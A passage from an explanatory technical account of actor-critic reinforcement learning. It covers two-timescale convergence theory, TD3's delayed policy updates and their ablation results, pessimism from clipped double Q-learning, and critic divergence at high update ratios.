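Lowering ν makes the critic's steps larger relative to the policy's, which shrinks the first term, but it also enlarges the second. When σ = 1, the two terms balance at ν = 0.5, where both fall as n₀^(−1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as many updates. This setting is just outside the classical conditions because the critic's squared steps have an infinite sum. The theorem also has a term for values that the critic cannot represent, which doesn't shrink with time.

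Panda and Bhatnagar tested the algorithm on three small tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, and the actor's parameters moved steadily closer to an estimate of the best ones. That estimate came from running the same algorithm for longer, so the experiment shows that training converges, but not that it converges to the best policy.

### Leader and follower

Game theory offers a way to reduce the harm from the critic's lag without simply slowing the actor. In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and takes into account how a follower will respond. Zheng, Fiez and colleagues (2021), in *Stackelberg Actor-Critic*, cast the actor as leader and the critic as follower, whose best response w*(θ) is the critic that fits the current policy. If J(θ, w) is the critic's estimate of the actor's performance, an ordinary actor follows only the first term of

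∂J/∂θ + (dw*/dθ) × ∂J/∂w

The second term accounts for how the critic will change once the actor has moved.

In one example, the reward is −θ²/5 and the critic estimates it as wθ. The critic's best response is w = −θ/5, so an ordinary actor follows a slope of −θ/5 even when the critic has converged. The true slope is −2θ/5, and the second term in the Stackelberg update supplies the missing half. With ordinary updates, the two parameters circled the solution many times before reaching it, while the Stackelberg updates reached it directly.

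Zheng and colleagues also tested the idea with neural networks on simulated control tasks. In pole balancing, their actor did better with one critic update per actor update than an ordinary actor did with 80. Anticipating the critic's response can reduce the number of critic updates needed, at least on an easy task. But their convergence theorem still requires β/α to go to zero, and it applies only near a solution.

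They also tried the reverse in DDPG, with the critic as leader and the actor as follower, as in the critic-actor algorithms. This beat plain DDPG on all but one task, but making the actor the leader worked better in every comparison. They think this is because a critic minimising a squared error has a well-defined best response, while an actor's objective is often close to linear. The best response to a linear objective is to go as far as possible in one direction, much like the football agent whose kicks went past their limits.

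Manivannan and Venkataraman (2026), in *Second-Order Actor-Critic Methods for Discounted MDPs via Policy Hessian Decomposition*, use the same separation of speeds to justify ignoring the critic's response. Their actor update uses the curvature of the return and treats Q as locally constant because a fast critic is "quasi-stationary". This assumption simplifies the computation, but two-timescale theory does not establish it. In the theory, the actor is nearly still relative to the critic, and a fast critic readjusts whenever the actor moves. Zheng and colleagues' second term includes this response.

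The question of relative speed also arises in generative adversarial networks (GANs). A generator network produces images, a discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones, and the generator trains to make the discriminator fail. In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) gave the two networks separate learning rates. Using Borkar's theory, they proved that under its assumptions training converges to a point where neither network can improve through a small change of its own. Separate rates also produced better images than a shared rate in their experiments. The parallel with actor and critic is incomplete because a GAN's two networks have opposed objectives, whereas a critic trains only for accuracy, not to make the actor fail.

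### Where deep networks break the assumptions

Fujimoto and colleagues appealed to two-timescale theory when they delayed TD3's actor updates, but deep actor-critic algorithms violate most of the theory's conditions. These algorithms usually use constant learning rates, so the ratio β/α never goes to zero. This makes them closer to the algorithms covered by single-timescale proofs, which also assume linear critics.

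With a linear critic, data from the current policy, and a frozen actor, the critic has one correct solution to converge to, and that solution changes smoothly with the policy. A neural network critic may have several solutions, and its features change during training, so they are not guaranteed to keep spanning the score functions. DDPG's actor has no score functions because it always outputs the same action in a given state. If a critic that bootstraps from old data has no stable solution, slowing the actor does not create one.

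The algorithms analysed in the proofs also include safeguards against parameters growing without bound. Panda and Bhatnagar project the critic's parameters back into a bounded region after every update. Konda and Tsitsiklis shrink the actor's step proportionately as the critic's parameters grow, so inflated estimates can't produce huge policy changes. DDPG has no such projection. Its optimiser, Adam, divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size, which limits the actor's steps in a similar way but doesn't prevent the critic from diverging. Because Adam rescales the steps, the ratio of the two learning rates no longer equals the β/α of the theory.

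Exploration is the hardest assumption to meet. In Konda and Tsitsiklis's simplest setting, every action must keep a positive probability in every state, and under any policy the agent must have at least some minimum probability of reaching a particular state within a fixed number of steps. For continuous states, they replace the second requirement with a more general stability condition, which they call one of their most restrictive assumptions. A hopper that has settled into shuffling may almost never reach the states of a full jump, and the noise DDPG adds to its torques does not guarantee that it will.

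The two critics also learn from different data. Konda and Tsitsiklis's critic learns from one continuous run of the changing policy, and they point out that recent episodes remain informative as long as the actor changes slowly. DDPG's critic trains mostly on much older steps from its replay buffer, which are less informative about the current policy.

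## What did TD3 show about delaying the policy?

Two-timescale theory supports having the critic learn faster than the actor, but it doesn't provide a usable ratio. The standard ratio of one actor update for every two critic updates comes from the 2018 paper in which Fujimoto and colleagues turned DDPG into TD3 (Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient). "Twin" refers to a second critic and "delayed" to the slower actor. TD3 did much better than DDPG on most tasks, but the paper's ablations attribute far more of the gain to the second critic than to the delay.

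### How an actor update produces overestimation

The argument starts from a single update. Let Q be the true value of an action if the robot then continues with its current policy, and let Q̂ be the critic's estimate. The actor takes a small step up the slope of Q̂, which gives the policy π_approx. If it knew Q, it could take a step of the same length up the slope of Q instead, which would give π_true. Averaged over states, three inequalities link the two policies:

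- Q̂(π_approx) ≥ Q̂(π_true), because the step to π_approx goes in the direction that raises Q̂ fastest.
- Q(π_true) ≥ Q(π_approx), because the step to π_true goes in the direction that raises Q fastest.
- Q̂(π_true) ≥ Q(π_true), by assumption.

Together they give Q̂(π_approx) ≥ Q(π_approx), so the critic overestimates the policy that the actor actually moves to, or at best gets it right.

The assumption is that the critic does not underestimate, on average, the policy that a correct update would produce. Suppose the actor has two parameters and the current policy is worth 100, which the critic estimates correctly. The true value rises by 3 per unit of the first parameter and doesn't depend on the second. The critic's estimate also rises by 3 per unit of the first parameter, but it wrongly rises by 4 per unit of the second. A correct step of length 1 would reach a policy worth 103, and the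 critic's estimate would also be 103. The actor instead follows the critic's slopes, moving 0.6 along the first parameter and 0.8 along the second, where the critic's estimate is 105 and the true value is 101.8.

If the critic's estimates were 5 lower everywhere, their slopes would be the same and the actor would move to the same place, but the estimate there would be 100, which is too low. The assumption rules this case out. In both cases, though, the update moves the critic's error upwards by 3.2, and a step a tenth as long would move it upwards by 0.32. The argument covers one update and leaves out the critic's learning. Whether these small increases accumulate depends on how much of each one the critic's learning removes before the next.

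Fujimoto and colleagues then measured the bias in DDPG's value estimates over a million steps on Hopper and on Walker2d, a two-legged walking task. They averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and compared them with the discounted returns of 1,000 episodes that started from states in the replay buffer and followed the current policy. The estimates were clearly higher than the returns on both tasks. This shows that DDPG overestimates values during training, but not how much of the error would disappear if the policy were held fixed.

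### What the Hopper experiment supports

Fujimoto and colleagues compared fixed and learning policies on Hopper, using target networks that moved towards the current ones at a rate τ of 1, 0.1 or 0.01 per update. At τ = 1 there is effectively no target network. The value estimates diverged only when the policy was learning and the targets moved fast.

*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, the TD3 paper, attributes the failure to the interaction between the actor and the critic. A poor policy makes the value estimates diverge, and wrong estimates in turn make the policy poor. The paper therefore proposes delaying the actor's updates "until the value error is as small as possible".

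The experiment supports the diagnosis better than it supports delaying the policy as a remedy. It compared an actor that never updates, which amounts to an infinite delay, with one that updates normally, and tested nothing in between. A slower target network, rather than a slower actor, kept the estimates stable while the policy was learning.

### The three changes to DDPG

Before settling on a second critic, Fujimoto and colleagues tried adapting Double DQN, van Hasselt and colleagues' remedy for overestimation in Q-learning. Double DQN chooses an action with one network and values it with another. In the actor-critic version, the current actor chooses the next action and the target critic values it. This version overestimated about as much as DDPG because the actor changes so slowly that the current and target networks remain nearly alike and share most of their errors.

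They next tried an older scheme, Double Q-learning, with two actors and two critics, where each critic's targets use the other critic's estimates. This reduced the bias without removing it. The two critics share a replay buffer and learn from each other, so they are not independent, and in some states the second critic rates the first actor's action even higher than the first critic does. TD3 therefore takes the lower of the two estimates:

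y = r + γ min(Q₁′(s′, a′), Q₂′(s′, a′))

The primes on Q mark the target networks. This method, called clipped double Q-learning, trains both critics towards the same target and uses a single actor, which follows the slope of the first critic.

Suppose the first critic values the hopper's hard push at 300 and the second values it at 120, while its true value is 55. With a reward of 3, taking the lower estimate gives the preceding step a target of about 122, whereas using the first critic alone would give 300. Taking the minimum does not directly stop the actor from following the first critic's gradient towards the push, but it limits how much of the inflated value spreads to earlier steps.

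Fujimoto and colleagues proved that the method converges to the correct values when each critic is a lookup table and the robot tries every action in every state infinitely often. Both tables move towards the same target, so the gap between them shrinks at every update and taking the minimum eventually adds no error. Two neural networks are not guaranteed to agree in this way.

TD3 trains both critics at each environment step, on one minibatch of 100 transitions. It delays the policy by training the actor only at every second step (d = 2), when it also moves all the target networks 0.5% of the way towards the current ones.

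The last change, target policy smoothing, reduces the effect of narrow false peaks in the critic's estimates. A deterministic actor can settle on a peak a few hundredths of a torque unit wide, and the critic's targets then include the peak's full value. TD3 adds noise to the action in the target, drawn with a standard deviation of 0.2 and clipped to ±0.5. Suppose the action is a single torque and a peak 0.05 wide has an estimate of 300 in a region otherwise worth 55. The noisy action lands on the peak only a tenth of the time, so the average target falls to about 79. Averaging over the noise would barely reduce a broad error.

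### How much the delay contributed

Fujimoto and colleagues ran each version ten times, for a million steps each time, and averaged the returns from the last ten evaluations. The re-tuned DDPG in the table has TD3's network design and settings but none of the three changes.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without the delay | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
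| TD3 without smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| TD3 without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Re-tuned DDPG | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Re-tuned DDPG with the delay | 7,589 | 1,465 | 2,460 | 896 |

With TD3's other two changes in place, delaying the policy raised the score by 37% on Hopper and 11% on Ant, and lowered it slightly on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The delay's separate effect was therefore mixed, and the statement by Fujimoto and colleagues that it "generally improves performance" somewhat overstates the result.

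The table has no measure of spread, but the paper's main results give standard deviations for full TD3's best scores: 115 on Hopper, 540 on Walker2d, 859 on HalfCheetah and 1,000 on Ant. If the version without the delay varied as much, the difference between two ten-run averages on Ant would have a standard error of about 450, and the version with the delay scored only 431 higher. The differences on HalfCheetah and Walker2d are also smaller than their standard errors. Only the difference on Hopper is larger than its standard error, and it would remain fairly convincing even if the runs without the delay had varied nearly ten times as much as the runs with it.

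Removing the minimum did far more damage. Scores fell by 80% on Ant and by more than 40% on both Hopper and Walker2d. This version of TD3 kept the delay of two and the smoothing, but on Ant they did not make up for the missing second critic. HalfCheetah, however, scored slightly higher without the minimum, and its highest score, 10,307, came from the Double DQN variant, which overestimates values.

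### What else changes with the delay

TD3 updates its target networks only when it updates the actor, so they need about 400 critic updates to close 63% of a gap at d = 2, against about 200 at d = 1. Slower targets had already prevented divergence on Hopper, so they may explain some or all of the delay's benefit there. An extra run with d = 2 and τ = 0.01 could have separated the effect of slower targets from that of less frequent actor updates, because the targets would move as fast as they do without the delay while the actor would still update half as often.

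The delay also halves the actor's training, from about a million updates to about 500,000. On a task where the critic is already good enough, this only hurts performance, and the mixed scores may reflect both better estimates and a less trained actor. Fujimoto and colleagues expected a longer delay to reduce error accumulation further, but kept d at 2 because too few actor updates "would cripple learning".

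This limit arose because the critics trained only once per environment step, with or without the delay. The ablation therefore tests the effect of updating the actor less often, not of training the critics more. A delay of two minibatches is also much shorter than waiting until the value error is as small as possible. Delaying the actor longer without giving it too few updates requires more critic updates per step, which later studies of update ratios tried.

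TD3 updated its actor half as often as DDPG did but with ten times the learning rate, so its actor's nominal speed was five times that of DDPG's. The re-tuning as a whole accounts for most of the improvement on HalfCheetah, where it raised DDPG's score from 3,163 to 8,401 before Fujimoto and colleagues added any of TD3's three changes.

Parisi and colleagues tested the delay independently on a linear-quadratic regulator, a control task whose true values can be computed exactly. They gave the critic either quadratic features, which fit the true values exactly with 15 parameters, or cubic features, which have 35 parameters and can overfit. With quadratic features, TD3 learned faster without the delay. With cubic features, it diverged in six of 50 runs without the delay and in two with it. A plain deterministic actor-critic diverged in 24 of 50, so most of the added stability came from TD3's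 other changes. If the runs were independent, a difference as large as six against two would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The pattern still makes sense, because a delay can only help if the critic has errors to correct while the actor is held fixed.

Parisi and colleagues also penalized the actor's objective for the mismatch between the critic's estimates and its targets, which discourages large steps when the critic is inconsistent. With TD3 and the cubic features, no run diverged, but learning was so slow that none converged within the limit of 12,000 steps. When they removed the delay, every run converged.

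Researchers still use a delay of two, although the evidence for it has not held up. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) uses it to train a simulated underwater vehicle to follow a pipeline. TD3's first author, Fujimoto, has since worked with D'Oro and colleagues on MR.Q, introduced in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which updates the actor and critic equally often. Its target networks stay fixed for a set number of steps and then copy the current ones. MR.Q's competitive results show that an algorithm can do without a separate policy delay, but it differs from TD3 in too many other ways to show that TD3 would have performed better without one.

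### The objection that the minimum is too pessimistic

Taking the lower of two critics' estimates to counter overestimation may make the estimate too low. He and Hou (2020), in *Reducing Estimation Bias via Weighted Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, proved that when two unbiased critics have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, their minimum is too low by σ/√π on average, or about 0.56σ. Bootstrapping can multiply this shortfall. If σ were 1 everywhere and γ were 0.99, it could build up to about 56. In a simulated Ant task, He and Hou found that DDPG overestimated values and TD3 underestimated them.

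Real critics are neither unbiased nor independent. Saglam, Duran and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods*, worked out the more general case. If both critics overestimate by ε on average and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the average error of the minimum is

ε − σ√((1 − ρ)/π)

With ε = 5 and σ = 10, the minimum of the two critics' estimates is 0.6 too low when their errors are independent and 3.2 too high when the errors have a correlation of 0.9. Saglam and colleagues argue that delaying the actor makes the critics less correlated, which makes underestimation more likely. If they are right, taking the minimum and delaying the actor both lower the estimate, and together they can lower it too far. When they tracked TD3 over a million steps, its critics overestimated at first and later underestimated.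 The underestimation kept growing on Ant but levelled off on tasks such as Humanoid.

Fujimoto and colleagues preferred some underestimation to overestimation, because a policy avoids actions with low estimates and so does not spread their values through the targets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, defends taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates on similar grounds, because underestimation may slow improvement, but overestimation drives the actor towards actions that only look good.

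The main objection is based on the same avoidance. Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, call the problem "pessimistic underexploration". Suppose the lower estimate has a false peak at the actor's current action and is too low further away. The policy narrows around the peak and stops sampling the distant actions that would reveal the mistake. If the critic overrates a hard push, the hopper tries it and falls, and the falls correct the estimate. If the critic underrates a good push, the hopper may never try it. More data from the current policy will not correct that error, so taking the minimum can replace a temporary overestimate with a lasting underestimate.

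Ciosek and colleagues' algorithm trains the actor on a lower bound of the value estimate but explores with a second policy that aims for an upper bound, the critics' mean plus a multiple of their disagreement. The distance between the two policies is limited. On Humanoid, the algorithm learned from less experience than earlier methods. It updates its actor as often as its critics. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) also identifies underexploration as a problem and uses a second actor to address it.

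Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025), in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, found signs of the problem in Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards its policy for some randomness and takes the minimum of two critics' estimates. They shrank the actor, in some runs to 1% of its original size. Performance and the critics' estimates both fell, and the small actors collected worse training data. The lower estimates are weak evidence by themselves, since a weaker policy should have a lower value. The better evidence is that they often restored much of the lost performance by replacing the minimum with the mean or even the maximum.

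The best way to compute TD3's target from its two critics varies by task. *Exploiting Estimation Bias in Clipped Double Q-Learning* (Turcato, Sinigaglia and colleagues, 2024) compared targets that used the minimum, the mean, the maximum or a randomly chosen critic, with the rest of TD3 unchanged. The minimum did best on Ant, Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, and the maximum did best on Reacher and Swimmer. The same reversal appeared in a small problem where one choice ends the episode with no reward and the other leads to a noisy reward. An optimistic error helps when the uncertain option is the better one. The agent that used the minimum struggled to learn when the noisy reward averaged +1, and the agent that used the maximum struggled when it averaged −1.

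*Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) reports that reducing overestimation did not always improve performance. *ADDQ* (2025) adapts the correction for overestimation locally instead of always taking the lower estimate, but it performed far worse than that simpler method in its tests on simulated robots.

The largest comparison suggests that taking the minimum may be making up for a weakness in the critic's network. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) tested more than 60 versions of SAC on 14 tasks in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard range, reduced overestimation more than methods designed for that purpose. After they regularised the network in ways like this, taking the minimum often made performance worse. TD3's original critics had no layer normalisation, so its ablation may overstate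 how much a better-built critic needs the minimum.

Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible result in *FastTD3*, a version of TD3 that trains humanoid robots in many simulations at once. Without layer normalisation, taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates generally worked better than averaging them, and they recommend tuning the choice for each task.

The effect of taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates differs even between two versions of the hopper task. In the version from OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, a fall ends the episode, and both Fujimoto and colleagues and Turcato and colleagues found that the minimum helps. In the DeepMind Control Suite version, the episode continues after a fall. There, Nauman and colleagues found that the minimum does harm that other regularisation can't undo, and some of Mastikhina and colleagues' small actors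 did better without it than a full-sized actor did with it. The consequences of a fall may explain the difference. When a fall ends the episode, trying an action that the critic overrates can forfeit all later reward, but when the episode continues, trying it loses little reward and yields data that correct the critic.

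## Does giving the critic more updates always help?

Extra critic updates help when the critic trains towards fixed targets, such as observed rewards. When the targets contain the critic's own estimates, many updates on little data can push those estimates far above any achievable return. The clearest evidence of the benefit comes from a task with no future rewards, and the evidence of the harm comes from simulated robot tasks.

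### Training the critic until its error is small

Shah and colleagues ran more than 33,000 experiments on their pump task. At each step the actor picks three numbers between 0 and 20, which set how strongly a standard controller reacts to the current error in the water flow, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The controller then runs the pump for 55 simulated seconds. The reward, between −1 and 0, measures how closely the flow followed its target. Nothing carries over to the next step, so the critic only has to predict the immediate reward for a given choice of three numbers.

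In most of the experiments, the number of critic updates depended on the critic's error. After each step, the algorithm draws a minibatch of up to 512 past steps, computes the critic's mean squared error on it and makes one update. It repeats this until the error falls below 0.001 or it has made 100 updates, and only then updates the actor. Fujimoto and colleagues had proposed delaying TD3's actor until the value error was small, but in practice they waited for two critic updates without checking the error.

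Shah and colleagues compared this rule with fixed numbers of critic updates, using SAC and the best learning rate for each combination. They measured variability as the standard deviation across runs divided by the size of the average reward. Results were worst with one critic update per step. When the actor was also updated ten times per step, variability was about 11 times as high as under the adaptive rule for Gaussian policies and 5 times as high for beta policies, and average reward was lower.

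Ten or 100 critic updates per step avoided the worst failures. Shah and colleagues say these settings performed comparably, but also conclude that the adaptive rule beat every fixed number in all but one configuration. The large gain therefore comes from giving the critic enough updates, and the adaptive rule's main advantage is that the designer doesn't have to find that number by trial and error.

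The designer still has to choose an error threshold, and a suitable one depends on how noisy the rewards are. The rewards in the main experiments had noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, so even a perfect critic would have a squared error of about 0.0001, a tenth of the threshold. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a perfect critic's error would usually be well above the threshold, so the rule would use all 100 updates at nearly every step.

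Widening the critic's layers from 64 to 256 units also made results less variable at every learning rate and for every type of policy tested. Shah and colleagues attribute this to lower critic error, since the adaptive rule trains the larger network long enough to use its extra capacity.

### When a fast actor does no harm

With 30 actor updates per step instead of 1, Beta policies earned clearly more reward and varied less between runs. Gaussian policies earned about the same reward, but their variability between runs rose fourfold with SAC and roughly doubled with GreedyAC and PPO.

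Beta policies may benefit from extra actor updates because they learn slowly. With one actor update per step, they often needed two or three times as many steps as Gaussian policies to approach their final performance. With ten, that difference largely disappeared. More updates don't necessarily make an actor's behaviour change quickly, so the extra ones may only have brought beta policies up to a normal speed. These runs also used the adaptive rule, which kept the critic's error low. When the critic had only one update per step, ten actor updates made beta policies unreliable too.

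The PPO result suggests that a fast actor's instability comes partly from its own training, not only from a lagging critic. On this task, PPO has no critic that rates actions. It uses observed rewards with a running average as a baseline, yet more actor updates still made its Gaussian policies less consistent.

Raising a Gaussian actor's learning rate was riskier than giving it more updates, but only when the critic's learning rate was 0.03, the highest tested. Shah and colleagues therefore attribute the collapse to large simultaneous changes to both networks. One likely reason is that an actor making ten small updates recomputes the critic's slope after each one, while an actor making one large update can overshoot the critic's peak.

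### What a one-step task leaves out

On the pump task, the correct value of an action never changes, because no later decision affects it. On a task like the hopper, the critic has to learn new values whenever the policy changes, which is harder when the actor learns faster. Shah and colleagues expect the relationship between the actor's and critic's update counts to be more complex in such tasks.

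The pump task also has no bootstrapping. Its critic can overfit, but the critic's target is an observed reward between −1 and 0, so its errors cannot enter its targets and grow.

Without bootstrapping, a small training error is also better evidence of the critic's accuracy. A mean squared error of 0.001 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.03 in the predicted reward. With bootstrapping and γ = 0.99, a constant mismatch of that size would add up to a value error of about 3. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this difference but still expect the adaptive rule to help similarly in tasks with many steps.

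Even on the pump task, the adaptive rule measures the critic's error on stored actions, not on the action the actor will choose next. In the earlier example with reward −a², the critic had zero error at a = 0 but the wrong slope. The adaptive rule would have stopped after one update there, and the actor would still have taken its first wrong step.

### Many updates on little data

Researchers raise update ratios mainly to learn more from each step of experience. They usually give the actor and the critic extra updates together, so their experiments don't test a faster critic on its own.

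*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) attributes the failures at high update ratios to primacy bias, a tendency to overfit early experience that damages later learning. In the paper's most extreme test, a SAC agent controlling a four-legged robot collected 100 steps of data, made 100,000 updates on them and then trained normally. It had not recovered after almost a million more steps.

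In a milder test, an agent with nine updates per step performed poorly, but a new agent that started with the first agent's replay buffer learned quickly. The buffer therefore held enough information to learn the task, but the first agent's networks could no longer learn from it.

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, questioned whether this is overfitting, which should leave a critic accurate on its training data and wrong elsewhere. They had a SAC agent collect 1,000 steps on a task where a robot finger spins an object, then make 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates. The critic's estimates grew enormously even for the actions in its training data, although no return in these tasks can exceed 100, since the reward is at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99.

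These agents eventually learned, but they took longer the more updates they had made at the start. Nikishin and colleagues' agent may have done worse because it had a tenth as much data or because its task was harder. In either case, a temporary error can last for most of a training run once the estimates have grown large enough.

In a further experiment, Hussing and colleagues penalised the actor during the initial updates for choosing actions unlike those in the buffer. The critic's estimates still grew, but much less. This suggests that much of the divergence starts when the actor moves towards untried actions.

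In the other experiment, Hussing and colleagues changed the optimiser. When they replaced Adam with plain gradient descent with momentum, the divergence almost disappeared. With RMSProp, which keeps Adam's division by recent gradient size but drops its momentum, the divergence was larger than with Adam. They also changed the networks' activation function for this test, because the actor itself diverged under plain gradient descent with the original one. The result may therefore not hold for every network.

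The problem also occurs without artificial starts. With 32 updates per step on a humanoid running task, the critic's estimates diverged at unpredictable times, including late in training. Taking the minimum of two critics' estimates did not prevent this.

### How extra updates can enlarge an error

A critic with one trainable parameter, w, shows how this can happen. Suppose the buffer contains a single step, which earned no reward. The episode ends after one more action, also without reward, so every correct value is 0. The critic estimates the recorded action's value as w. In the next state, it estimates the values of two actions the robot has never tried as 2w and 0.5w. Training starts at w = 1.

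The actor chooses the action rated 2w. With γ = 0.99, the target for the recorded step is 1.98w, which is higher than the current estimate of w, so the critic raises w. With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098. The error therefore grows by about 10% after one update, by a factor of 20 after 32, and by a factor of more than 11,000 after 100. A slow target network would delay this growth but not stop it.

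If the actor chose the action rated 0.5w instead, the target would be 0.495w and each update would shrink w by about 5%. New data would also help. Once the robot had tried the overrated action and received no reward, an update on that step would cut w by 40%, more than offsetting the 10% increase from the other step. Whether extra critic updates help therefore depends on which action the actor chooses and whether the buffer contains its result.

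The adaptive rule would make the problem worse in this example. The critic's error on the recorded step is 0.98w, which grows with every update, so the rule would make all 100 critic updates before updating the actor. Shah and colleagues expect the rule to work with bootstrapping, but this example shows that it needs testing on tasks where the critic can diverge.

Voelcker and colleagues give a general version of the argument for a critic with fixed features. Its training is sure to be stable if a certain matrix is positive definite, meaning roughly that training shrinks every possible error. They split that matrix into two parts:

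Σᵢ Dᵢ(I − γPΠᵢ) + γ Σᵢ DᵢP(Πᵢ − Π)

Here Πᵢ is an earlier policy that collected some of the data, Dᵢ records how often it visited each state and action, P describes how the environment responds, and Π is the current policy. The first part is what the matrix would be if each earlier policy were evaluating itself, and it does not make training unstable. The second part is zero if the policy has not changed, but it can make training unstable if the current policy prefers actions that the earlier ones rarely took. The formula does not include the number of critic updates, so more updates only continue what the critic is already doing, whether that is converging or diverging.

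### Normalisation and resets

Hussing and colleagues changed the critic's architecture to prevent divergence. The critic's last hidden layer turns a state and action into a list of features, x, and the output layer takes a weighted sum of them. They divided the features by their overall length before this sum:

f(x) = x / ‖x‖

Unusually large features can then no longer give an untried action a huge estimate. No estimate can exceed the length of the output layer's weight vector. In the one-number example, normalisation would change the multipliers 1, 2 and 0.5 all to 1. The target would be 0.99w, so w would shrink by 0.1% per update. The error would stop growing, but it would take about 700 updates to halve.

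With this change, the finger-spinning agent started learning immediately after 100,000 initial updates. On a benchmark of 15 simulated control tasks, the normalised critic with 8 updates per step matched the average performance of ordinary SAC with 32 updates and periodic resets. On tasks with a simulated dog, SAC with resets did no better than random actions, while SAC with normalisation performed well even at one update per step.

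A reset gives the networks new random weights but keeps the replay buffer. Nikishin and colleagues reset SAC's networks every 200,000 steps, which raised its typical score on simulated control tasks from 501 to 656. The benefit grew with the update ratio. At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled performance. At 128 and 256, SAC could barely learn most tasks without resets but did reasonably well with them. The new critic has a large buffer from the start, so it avoids the early phase of many updates on little data. But the agent performs badly for a while after each reset, and resets can't help if it never finds reward between them, which may explain their failure on the dog tasks.

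Hussing and colleagues also used resets to look for problems that normalisation had not solved. Their normalised agent did slightly worse with 32 updates per step than with 8. Resetting only the actor recovered a meaningful part of the lost performance, so some of the damage from frequent updates comes from the actor's training. Resetting the critic as well improved performance further.

Part of the remaining problem may be pessimism from taking the minimum of two critics' estimates. On the DeepMind Control Suite's hopping task, ordinary SAC with resets beat the normalised agent, but the normalised agent did better once Hussing and colleagues removed the second critic. This agrees with the evidence that taking the minimum does harm on that version of the hopper. In some other environments, however, learning became unstable with one critic.

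### How later work revises the diagnosis

The same first authors, Voelcker and Hussing, later emphasised the critic's errors for untried actions. Normalisation limits the size of those errors but doesn't make the estimates accurate. In MAD-TD, their modification of TD3, a learned model predicts the results of the current policy's actions, and these predictions make up 5% of each minibatch. The early overestimation disappeared. On the dog tasks, extra updates had stalled or reduced performance without the predictions, but improved it or held it steady when the predictions were included.

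When the model predicted the results of random actions instead, performance fell almost to the level without predictions. Performance therefore depended on data about the current policy's choices, not simply on more data. Resets added little to MAD-TD, and Voelcker and colleagues found no sign that primacy bias affected it, though they don't rule out this bias in other settings.

*A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) defends the older explanation. It argues that resets are not enough because old steps still dominate the minibatches. Suppose an agent draws one minibatch of 256 per step, evenly from everything stored so far. After 400,000 steps, it has used a step stored at time 1,000 about 1,500 times and one stored at time 390,000 about six times. If the networks were reset at step 200,000, the current ones would have trained on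 the old step about 180 times and on the recent one still only about six times. The paper proposes sampling old steps less often. Its supporting experiment was small, but the networks already used layer normalisation, so the imbalance may matter even when the critic doesn't diverge.

*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between many of a network's units no longer responding to their inputs and value estimates that keep growing. Researchers often group these two symptoms together as a loss of the ability to learn. Across 612 runs with very wide critics, the paper found that agents could keep improving despite many inactive units. On HalfCheetah with 16 updates per step, more than three quarters of the critic's units were inactive, yet returns were still rising after 60,000 steps.

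Growth in a critic's estimates predicted divergence much better than its share of inactive units did. On the walking task Walker2d with 4 updates per step, 31 of 64 critics diverged within 80,000 steps. How fast the estimates had grown by step 15,000 predicted fairly well which runs would diverge first, and on Ant it predicted the order almost perfectly. The share of inactive units was no better than chance on either task. *R2R2* also treats the degradation of a network's internal features as a separate problem from unstable values, one that has received less attention.

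Bu and colleagues' results also limit how far the warning about high ratios applies. Their critic networks had layers of 2,048 units and no normalisation. With standard layers of 256 units and smaller minibatches, none of 24 Walker2d runs diverged in 40,000 steps, even at 16 updates per step.

Layer normalisation prevented divergence in the wide critics as well. None of the 32 normalised runs diverged, compared with 17 of 32 without it. But among the 15 pairs in which neither run diverged, the median return was lower with normalisation (85) than without it (252). These returns come from very early in training (TD3 reaches about 4,500 on Walker2d after a million steps), so they don't show which critic would do better in the end.

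High update ratios can also work well if the designer adjusts other settings. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) found that the best batch size and learning rate both fall as the ratio rises. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) adds that larger networks can use larger batches, and that small errors in the batch size matter little. Bu and colleagues used the same large batch at every ratio, which may have made their high-ratio runs less stable.

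With these adjustments, Rybkin and colleagues could predict how much data an algorithm needs to reach a given level of performance at an update ratio σ:

data needed ≈ D_min + (β/σ)^α

D_min, β and α are constants fitted to each task and performance level. If D_min were 100,000 steps, for example, and the second term were 400,000 steps at σ = 1 with α = 0.5, the agent would need 500,000 steps with one update per step, 300,000 with four and 200,000 with 16. Even when training stays stable, extra updates can replace only part of the experience that an agent has to collect, which in this example could never fall below 100,000 steps.

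## How does a policy exploit a learned model of the world?

A policy exploits a learned dynamics model by moving towards states and actions for which the model wrongly predicts a good outcome. The model is accurate mainly where the agent has collected data, and training the policy for reward can lead the policy outside that data.

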